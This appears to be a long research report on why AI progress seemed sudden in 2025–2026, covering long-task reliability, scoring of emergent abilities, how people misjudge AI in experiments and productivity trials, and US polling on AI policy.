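People did better on long tasks than this rule predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Ord gives the rule's prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but squaring the probability at each doubling gives only 0.4%, so the gap is larger than he says. People may be better at correcting their own mistakes, or the average may mix skilled people with less skilled ones, which would also flatten the curve.

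Newer models also deviate from the rule. Under the rule, a model's 80% time horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's figures give a ratio of about a sixth for Claude Opus 4.5 and about a tenth for Opus 4.6. Compared with an agent that fails at a constant rate, these models fail more often on short tasks and less often on long ones.

Sinha and colleagues tested models on long tasks by giving them a list of words, each with a number attached, and asking them to look up one word per turn and keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but without reasoning, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes of their own, though reasoning models were largely unaffected. In a version where the model did many steps in one turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at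 four steps, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100. This may partly explain why Epoch AI found a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived.

On more realistic work, success falls less steeply than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on requests to simulated business software, both as single tasks and in chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the single tasks. At that rate, the formula predicts that it would complete about 35% of chains of 20, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not check every intermediate step. Wan and colleagues also think that a model that can handle the early part of a chain can usually handle the rest.

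*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) seems to show the opposite. In its long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and agents rarely recovered from an error. The two results can both be true if runs tend either to go well throughout or to go badly wrong, which is how *The Horizon Gap* (2026) summarises the research. Suppose half of all 20-step runs are perfect and the other half get every second step wrong. Average accuracy per step is then 75%. The formula predicts a success rate of 0.3% from that average, but the true rate is 50%.

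So p^n exaggerates how sharply success rises with accuracy. Chain length still matters. In Wan and colleagues' test, the models passed 93% of single tasks but 74% of 20-task chains, even after the researchers excluded chains that no model had solved.

### Scores that count only perfect answers

Researchers had already argued about similar arithmetic when comparing small and large language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

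*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of the apparent jumps in language models' abilities were created by the way they were scored. For example, suppose a model earns credit on an addition problem with a five-digit answer only if every digit is right. As its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

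Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems by how much of each answer was wrong. The answers were the same, but the sudden jump became a smooth improvement. When they used more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two of its 39 preferred scoring rules, both of which give no partial credit. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

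Critics replied that a smoother score can measure the wrong thing. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives the example of two models that answer a four-option test without using the questions. One always assigns 100% probability to the same option, and the other assigns 25% to each. The Brier score, a measure of error that Schaeffer and colleagues had used, is 1.5 for the first model and 0.75 for the second, even though neither is better at the task. The paper concludes that some abilities appear only once a model's training error falls below a threshold, whichever metric researchers use (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols among the tasks where performance still jumps.

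Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that a jump in ability can be real and still have a gradual cause. They trained hundreds of small models to add, with models of the same size differing only in their random starting point, and tested them on longer numbers than they had practised on. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could do this and a group that could not, and the split remained when the researchers scored them on a continuous scale. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. The researchers saw a similar split when they reset part of a small language model and retrained it 80 times.

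A company usually trains only one very large model per generation. If the chance that a model learns a skill rises from 40% to 60% between generations, the company may well see the skill go from absent to present. Nobody has trained enough frontier models to know whether chance affects their skills in this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, because sharp changes also appear in continuous scores and inside the models.

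For someone using AI at work, a score that gives no credit for partly correct work is often the right one. A program that is 95% correct but will not start is useless, so its owner gains a lot when the last errors are fixed. Schaeffer and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that anything changed suddenly inside the model, but the sudden improvement the user experiences is still real.

### Looking once a year

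If an ability doubles every four months, someone who checks once a year sees an eightfold increase, while someone who checks every week sees it grow by about 4% each time. In practice, companies release models at intervals, so a frequent user sees no improvement for weeks and then perhaps a 40% improvement if a new model comes every two months. That is still much less startling than an eightfold increase.

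The effect is stronger for long tasks. If an agent's error rate per step fell eightfold in a year, from 5% to 0.625%, the share of 50-step tasks it completed would rise from 8% to 73%. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) makes the same point about charts, where a few widely spaced points on a steep curve look like a sudden jump.

Most Americans have seen little of what frontier models can do. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 adults for Epoch AI in early March, when many programmers had been relying on agents for months. In the previous week, 49% had not used any AI service. Among those who had, 62% did only one or two quick tasks on their busiest day, and 9% (less than 5% of all adults) had ever used a system that completes tasks autonomously. 4% of adults paid for ChatGPT themselves. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about a quarter of Americans use chatbots every day, but that use may never involve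 an agent.

People with paid subscriptions also tend to use AI more for work. According to Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), 38% of employed users on free versions used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks. The share was 58% among those who paid for a subscription and 76% among those whose employer provided one. This may be because better access leads people to try harder tasks, or because those who already have harder tasks seek it out.

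A single product can include models of very different ages. Willison points out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than its users might expect, with knowledge that stopped in April 2024. He quotes Andrej Karpathy, who observed that this free voice mode could fumble very simple questions while OpenAI's best coding agent, a paid product, reorganised an entire code base in an hour. Someone who knew only one of the two could form a badly incomplete opinion of AI. In March, Karpathy said on a podcast that he did not think "a normal person" realised how dramatically programming had changed (Fortune, 2026).

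Some personal reports of a sudden shift may reflect when the person first used a tool, rather than when AI improved. *Feeling the AGI* (2026) is by someone who works with stock-market data and had followed AI since ChatGPT came out. He "felt the AGI" only in March 2026, the week his workplace signed up for Claude Code. The agent took a few minutes to build a tool for reports that had each taken up to an hour. Opus 4.5 had by then been available for more than three months. *Twice in Three Years* (2026), by a software developer, describes two similar shocks, in late 2022 and late 2025, and adds that "the capability built gradually in both cases".

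Changes in AI can feel large because people rarely encounter it, but that doesn't explain why many people feel them at the same time. If everyone checked on AI once a year on a random date, their surprises would be spread evenly over the year.

### Misjudging fast growth

People tend to extend a growing series by adding roughly the same amount each time, even when the series grows by a constant multiple. Suppose someone sees a time horizon rise from 2.5 hours to 5 hours in four months and expects another 2.5 hours every four months. That person predicts 12.5 hours a year later, but continued doubling gives 40 hours. The result will seem like a sudden acceleration, although the growth rate never changed.

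Psychologists have studied this mistake since the 1970s. *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2020) reports an online experiment in which people from several countries saw real COVID-19 case counts from the early weeks of an outbreak and predicted the counts for later weeks. Their predictions were too low. Respondents from countries at a later stage of the epidemic did worse, so living through rapid growth did not seem to correct the error. Showing people the raw numbers instead of a graph reduced the error.

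The closest evidence about AI comes from forecasting contests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which professional forecasters greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve on two benchmarks. They underestimated progress again in the follow-up for 2023, and AI experts were further off than the forecasters.

These misses are consistent with the bias but don't prove it. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so it does not grow exponentially for long, and a forecaster can guess too low for other reasons, such as expecting a technical obstacle. Caution about exponential growth can also be reasonable. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argued in February that METR's data fitted an S-shaped curve that had already passed its steepest point. METR's later estimates are evidence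 against this, because the longest horizon grew by more hours between November 2025 and April 2026 than in all the years before. But a forecaster who took the argument seriously in February could have guessed too low without misunderstanding exponential growth.

### Many people looking at once

A holiday or a famous post can concentrate surprises that would otherwise be spread over the year. Suppose programmers each retry coding agents twice a year on random dates. About 8% will try them in any given fortnight. If a quiet Christmas leads 40% to try them in the same fortnight, five times as many will report being surprised, even if the agents are no better than in the fortnight before. Reports from friends and colleagues then give others a reason to look. Karpathy also urged people to look, saying "you had to look as of December", according to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*.

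The most widely shared post of that winter was an essay that Matt Shumer, the head of a small AI company, published on X on 10 February 2026. The version Fortune printed the next day, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), compares the moment to the weeks before COVID-19 changed daily life. He writes that he can describe an app, leave his computer for four hours and return to finished work that is usually perfect.

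Shumer attributes the shock both to what AI can now do and to when people notice it. He compares it to realising that water "has been rising around you and is now at your chest", an image of steady change crossing a threshold. He also says that most people use free versions more than a year out of date, or judge AI by what they tried in 2024. Yet he insists that the new models "aren't incremental improvements". METR's measurements fit the water image better than they fit that claim. Shumer also sells AI products and asks readers to follow him for advice on models, so he benefits when they feel urgency.

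Two days after Shumer posted his essay, X had counted 73 million views, according to *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026), which warns that the site's numbers are not always reliable. One person can also account for many views. *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026) describes starting and stopping the essay a dozen times and expresses certainty that very few people had read it all. Even critics helped spread the essay's main claim. In *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply with nearly the same headline, Chilson and Frazier (2026) called Shumer's tone and conclusions irresponsible but agreed that AI could complete complex tasks at record speed.

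The essay's effect on what people did is much harder to see. The essay probably led far more people to talk about agents than to use them. A few days after it appeared, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly. Surveys by Epoch AI and Ipsos put weekly use of Claude, one of the two products Shumer recommended, at 3.0%, 4.4% and 4.3% of adults in three waves during March and April. Claude was the only service with a statistically significant rise (p = 0.045). But if Epoch AI tested ten services, at least one would show a rise that strong by chance more than a third of the time. All three waves also came after the essay, so they don't measure how many people used Claude before it.

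### Telling a jump in ability from a jump in notice

The explanations predict different things, and several can be true together.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability jumped | New models beat slightly older ones by far more than the trend on the same tasks | Results on a larger set of tasks stay on trend |
| Reliability passed a useful level | Gains are small on single steps and large on long tasks | Gains are the same at every length |
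| All-or-nothing scoring | The jump disappears when testers give partial credit | The jump remains under several sensible scores |
| Occasional contact | The longer since someone last looked, the bigger the surprise | Daily users and returning users report the same change |
| Misjudged growth | People who write down forecasts keep guessing too low | They guess too high about as often |
| Social spread | Reports cluster around holidays and viral posts | Reports follow model releases, including little-publicised ones |

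For a single benchmark, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump still appears when the score is continuous, when the prompts are different, and when easy and hard questions are examined separately. The jump is even more convincing if researchers can find a change inside the model that preceded it.

No single row of the table explains why progress felt sudden in the winter of 2025 to 2026. Opus 4.5 was probably close to METR's trend, yet Willison noticed a change even though he already knew Claude Code well. A gain in reliability that made agents worth using could explain both. For people who first tried an agent over Christmas or in March, the impression of a sudden change is better explained by their occasional contact with AI and by what they heard from others.

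As long as the old models remain available, researchers could use a blind test to separate the effect of using an agent for the first time from the effect of better models. They would ask programmers who have never used an agent to work with a model from either September or November 2025, without telling them which. If both groups were equally amazed, using an agent for the first time would explain most of the surprise. If the November group was much more impressed, the models' improvement would explain more of it.

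## Experiments on how people judge what AI can do

Nobody can check most personal reports of a leap in AI, because there is no known right answer to compare them with. In experiments, researchers can compare people's beliefs with measurements of what an AI system can do or how long some work takes. People expect too much of a system that has done something hard and too little of one that has made a silly mistake. In one trial, experienced programmers felt that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Most of these experiments used models from 2023 to 2025, so they are better evidence about people than about current AI.

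### Guessing from one answer

New users try a chatbot on a few questions and guess from its answers how well it would do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 such guesses for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* People on a survey site first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two large benchmarks and covered subjects from law to logic puzzles.

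With most pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed patterns that a small language model trained on their responses could predict. Mistakes had more influence than successes. The trained model predicted a 46% chance that a person would revise an estimate after seeing a wrong answer, and a 32% chance after a right one.

These habits work well for judging people, since someone who can apply a formula from economics can nearly always do simple arithmetic. But Llama-2, a model from Meta, applied the formula and got the arithmetic wrong. It also correctly identified what the philosopher David Hume thought morality was based on, but answered incorrectly when asked which was clearly wrong, stabbing someone or taking away a child's games as a punishment. In both cases, seeing the right answer had made people more confident that the model would get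 the other question right.

A better model can therefore give its users worse results. Vafa and colleagues define a model's accuracy in use as:

accuracy in use = Σ h(x) · t(x)

Here h(x) is the share of a user's questions that are question x, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. A benchmark's designer fixes h in advance, but users determine it by choosing what to ask. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its owner uses it only for that, so it is always right. A second model can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but, oddly, not basic calculus. Its owner assumes it can do all three and uses it equally for each, so it is right two thirds of the time, even though it can do more than the first model.

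To see whether this happens in practice, Vafa and colleagues compared eight models, using their trained model in place of human users. GPT-4 ranked first when right and wrong answers mattered equally, but last when mistakes mattered so much that a user would want to be 99% sure. In that last test, GPT-4 scored 0.379 on a scale from zero to one and the best model scored 0.392. That gap is small for a sample of 500 pairs of questions, so the ranking is less convincing than the individual failures.

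### When hard for people is not hard for AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied one cause of such errors: people assume AI finds the same things difficult as they do. They gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to adults and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT got 82% right and the adults 67%. But ChatGPT failed roughly one problem in five at every level of difficulty, including problems that almost every adult could solve.

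The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. For every 10-point increase in a problem's difficulty for people, predicted success fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants seem to have realised that human difficulty mattered less for ChatGPT, but they still gave it about half the weight they gave it for a person, even though it barely predicted how well ChatGPT did.

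In Dreyfuss and Raux's model of this mistake, a person perceives a problem's difficulty for AI as a mixture:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for AI

If λ is 0, the person judges the AI correctly, and if it is 1, the person judges it exactly like a human.

The mistake also affects what people learn about an AI from its successes and failures. Suppose a good student fails an easy problem 2% of the time and a weak student fails it 40% of the time. A teacher who sees a student fail that problem should multiply the odds that the student is weak by 20. On a hard problem that the good student fails 50% of the time and the weak one 90%, a failure should multiply those odds by only 1.8. Participants applied the same reasoning to ChatGPT. They lost more confidence in it after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and gained more after it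 solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one. But ChatGPT's failures on easy problems were no stronger a sign of weakness than its failures on hard ones.

Practice did not fully remove the habit. In another experiment, 117 people each made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or to an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best plan was to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 15% did, and the share who found the best plan rose from 55% to 73%. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

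People can also give up on a good system because of how it fails. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents some useless answers from a real parenting-advice chatbot, most of whose answers were very useful. In their example, a user asks which car seat to buy. One bad answer explains where in the car to put the seat, and another recommends baby food. A person could more easily have made the first mistake. Parents who saw the stranger kind of error lost 80% more confidence in the chatbot, although other parents had rated both kinds of answer equally useless. Only 39% of them then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable kind. Hardly anyone went on to use the chatbot, about 6 people in the first group and 15 in the second.

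### Do newer models make the habit safer?

No one appears to have repeated these experiments with the models of 2026. The most similar later study, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose when acting for a human user. On average, their predictions were much closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's. An earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be closely linked, and continue to expect this after seeing evidence against it.

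Current models are still uneven enough to mislead someone who judges them by one kind of task. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of 17 kinds of visual task that people found easy. Someone who saw only those failures would probably underestimate how well it writes software, while a programmer who used it only for software would overestimate how well it counts faces. Test scores can also mislead people about how well a model would do a job. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two models had the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, but neither met the standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch AI's office.

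How hard people find a task is sometimes a good guide to whether AI can do it. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models predicted the results of scientific experiments, and they were more accurate on the questions that people had rated as easier. The models' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. A user who relies on human difficulty may therefore judge AI's abilities accurately in one field and poorly in another, with no obvious way to tell the two apart.

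### Conversation as a sign of mind

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a chatbot that followed simple rules. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. People nonetheless attributed human qualities to it, a tendency researchers call the ELIZA effect.

ELIZA is a useful check on Turing tests because judges who are paying attention should be able to tell it from a person. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen included it in three of their studies: *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) and *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). The table shows how often judges thought each conversation partner was human.

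| Year | Set-up | Best AI model | ELIZA | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One partner, on a public website | GPT-4: 49.7% | 22% | 66% |
| 2024 | One partner, for five minutes | GPT-4: 54% | 22% | 67% |
| 2025 | A person and a machine at once, for five minutes | GPT-4.5: 73% | 23% | 27% when paired with GPT-4.5 |

The 2025 test followed Turing's original design most closely. In 1,023 games, judges compared a person and a machine side by side, which is usually harder for the machine because a judge can't call everyone human. The 284 participants were psychology students and people from a survey site, and in both groups judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person.

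GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games when the researchers told it to act like a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When they told it only to convince the judge that it was human, and gave it some background facts, it won 36%. GPT-4o, which also had no character to play, won 21%, slightly fewer than a chatbot from the 1960s. These results do not rank the systems by intelligence, since the same model could lose most of its games or win most of them depending on its instructions.

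Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested intelligence much less often. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, like those about chess and sums that Turing imagined a judge asking. Judges most often explained their choices by how their partners wrote or how the conversation flowed. Some of the most accurate judges picked the human because that partner did not know something an AI would have known. Saying something strange to see how each partner reacted also worked well, but few judges tried it.

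Some judges judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed rude or sarcastic, and they didn't expect an AI to behave like that. They were wrong about what AI is like, but they hadn't mistaken a simple program for a clever one.

Jones and Bergen argue that a machine cannot pass the test by tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than the real person in the other window. This is a fair defence of the result as a measure of how well a machine can impersonate someone, but it gives less support to a claim about AGI, because five minutes of small talk with a stranger shows very little of what people can do. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of humanlikeness, not a direct measure of intelligence.

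This helps explain why so few people announced that AI had reached AGI when GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test. Earlier results had also prepared anyone who followed the subject, since judges in 2023 were already close to chance at telling GPT-4 from a human.

Most people also distinguish sounding human from having a mind. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers how likely it was that some AI system could already have experiences such as seeing or feeling pain (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among researchers. The averages were higher, at 16% and 12%, because a minority thought it much more likely. Most of the public also believed that an AI would need such experience to work as a therapist or a judge. People who believe this could find a chatbot perfectly convincing in conversation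 and still think it falls short of human ability.

### Feeling faster and being slower

Programmers who say that AI has transformed their work are judging their own speed as well as the AI's ability. METR tested such judgments in early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

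The measure was the change in average time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A negative number means AI saved time. The researchers adjusted the result for each task's predicted difficulty because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder.

| Who | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
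| The developers, before starting | −24% |
| The developers, after finishing | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but developers thought AI had cut the time by a fifth. If they had been right, the job would have taken about 149 minutes without AI.

The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. They also recorded the times themselves. Their error was in judging AI's effect on their speed, because they could remember how long a task took with AI but had to guess how long it would have taken without it.

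Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The projects were also unusually difficult for AI to help with, because they averaged more than a million lines of code and the developers already knew them very well. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may partly explain why it felt quicker.

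The 19% slowdown does not describe the AI tools of late 2026. It comes from a study of 16 people, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, using models that coding agents have since far surpassed. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, warned that it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later. He had also withheld some important or daunting tasks from the study because he did not want to risk having to do them without AI. The finding about self-reports has lasted better. Skilled people who had just spent many hours with a tool were wrong about whether it had helped them.

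### Why METR had to change the experiment

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first, and more than 800 tasks. By February 2026, it no longer trusted the method. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain that more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

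Such choices hide the largest gains. Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on 40 of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20%. If the developer withholds 30 of the 40 tasks that AI speeds up, the researchers will measure a saving of only 7%.

The raw results showed a change from the first trial. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, ranging from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for new ones. METR thought the true savings were probably larger but called its data very weak evidence of how much larger. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have put off some developers. Some participants ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked,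 which made the time they spent on one task hard to define.

An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to adjust for the missing people and tasks. METR's data show a speed-up of about 6% overall, which the analysis raised to 20% by deliberately choosing assumptions that favour AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that recent models, unlike those of early 2025, made developers materially faster.

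Developers gave up paid work because they expected to lose so much by working without AI, which shows more conviction than an enthusiastic post. However, their refusals are evidence only of what they believed, and the participants in the first trial had also believed that AI helped them.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that a newer model can make a large difference to the same kind of work. The pilot did not measure how much faster either group was than people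 with no AI.

### What people report in 2026

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers, founders and other technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked respondents how much more valuable AI had made their work, the median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

AI can speed up work by more than it adds value, because it makes some optional tasks much quicker. A researcher might use it to build an interactive chart in ten minutes that would have taken a day by hand. But without AI the researcher might never have made the chart, and the project might have been almost as good. People who add up the hours saved on such tasks will overestimate how much more they are achieving.

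There are other reasons to doubt the reports. Excluding METR's own staff and their contacts, only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and heavy users of AI reported larger gains. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could find public work from only two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial and corrected their estimates, possibly too far.

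In the same survey, respondents put the increase in the value of their work at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. This looks like steady growth rather than a sudden jump, but the 2025 figure comes from memory and the 2027 figure is a prediction. March 2025 also falls within the period when METR's trial measured a slowdown, though in a different group.

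Records of output don't depend on people's memory, but they have other problems. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated, using standard economic assumptions, that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the result assumes that each line of code is as good as before.

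Some evidence from other companies contradicts that assumption. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work records from 718 firms that had adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both coding assistants and agents made coding more productive, but firms' software output did not rise as much. After firms adopted agents, colleagues took longer to review new code and sent a larger share of it back for changes. A programmer can therefore be right to feel faster even if the team gains much less, because some of the extra work falls to whoever checks the code.

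### Which way people err, and by how much

Marking down personal reports of AI's abilities by a fixed amount would not correct them, because people both overestimate and underestimate AI. They tend to expect too much of it on other tasks after seeing it succeed at something hard, and too little after seeing it make a foolish mistake. In one small trial, people overestimated their speed with AI by 39 percentage points, but no later experiment has measured felt and actual speed in the same people.

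By 2026 the disagreement was mostly about how much AI helps. Working three times as fast means taking 67% less time, whereas METR's raw trial results from late 2025 were reductions of 4% and 18%. The trial missed some of the largest gains and the survey probably exaggerated gains, so the actual time saving for many programmers is likely to be somewhere in the wide range between these figures. Anthropic's staff also estimated their own time savings, but METR's figures can't be used to check those estimates because they come from other workers.

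None of these experiments asked people whether AI had reached AGI. But Dreyfuss and Raux also modeled mathematically what happens when people judge a steadily improving AI as if it were human. In their model, these people adopt the AI later than they should, and then use it even for tasks that humans do better. To them, AI could seem to change suddenly from useless to good at everything, even though its progress was gradual. Testing this would require following the same users through several generations of models.

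## Effects on public demands and on policy

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under stricter rules, but most already wanted this before coding agents became dependable in late 2025. In the most direct experiment on how beliefs about AGI affect public demands, telling people that transformative AI was near did not change which policies they supported. In Washington, politicians have used claims about AGI both to resist regulation and to demand it. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, it did not have to decide whether either was AGI.

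### What Americans wanted in 2026

AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Of these, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

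A Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% would not. Because the question included the possibility of slower development, the result is more informative than simple approval of safety. However, respondents were not told how long the delay would be, and some who would accept a month might refuse ten years.

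Fewer people want to stop AI development than to slow it. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on 18 September, was "Slow development but not stop it". Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Two weeks earlier, Public First had polled 2,064 adults for Politico and found that 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The gap between 30% and 48% probably arises because the Politico poll had no option to slow down. Its pause option also described AI as already "good enough", so people content with AI could have picked it without being afraid.

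The public is pessimistic as well as cautious. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, found that 40% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, 16% a positive effect, and 31% an equally positive and negative effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

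If the events of 2026 had convinced many more people that AI was advancing rapidly toward AGI, the share who thought it was moving too fast should have grown during the year. The table compares the AP-NORC result with earlier ones, including a 2023 figure from Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* and a poll of registered voters in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) described that poll as new on 3 February.

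| Date | Pollster | People polled | AI is moving too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Sentience Institute | US adults | 49% |
| Early 2026 | Fox News | Registered voters | 60% |
| February 2026 | Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults | 63% |
| May 2026 | The Economist/YouGov | Americans | 71% |
| September 2026 | AP-NORC | 2,140 US adults | 64% |

Between February and September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, two executives announced that AGI had arrived, and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Yet the share of people who thought AI was moving too fast hardly changed, from 63% in Pew's February poll to 64% in September. The comparison is rough because Pew let people answer "not sure", which 16% did. Excluding them raises Pew's figure to 75%, so the share would appear to have fallen by September.

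### Older than the turning point

Americans wanted caution in AI development well before programmers noticed a change in coding agents. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that in May 2025, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. Seven months later, Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reported that eight in ten voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Fox News published that poll on 18 December, before the holidays during which many programmers first tried the new agents.

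Many people also expected very capable AI but disagreed about when it would arrive. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey of 2,000 adults from late September and early October 2025. The survey defined "expert-level AI" as systems that work independently and match skilled human experts on a wide range of tasks, which is close to AGI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that three quarters of respondents thought developers would build it. But the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that most did not support developing it until it was proven safe and controllable.

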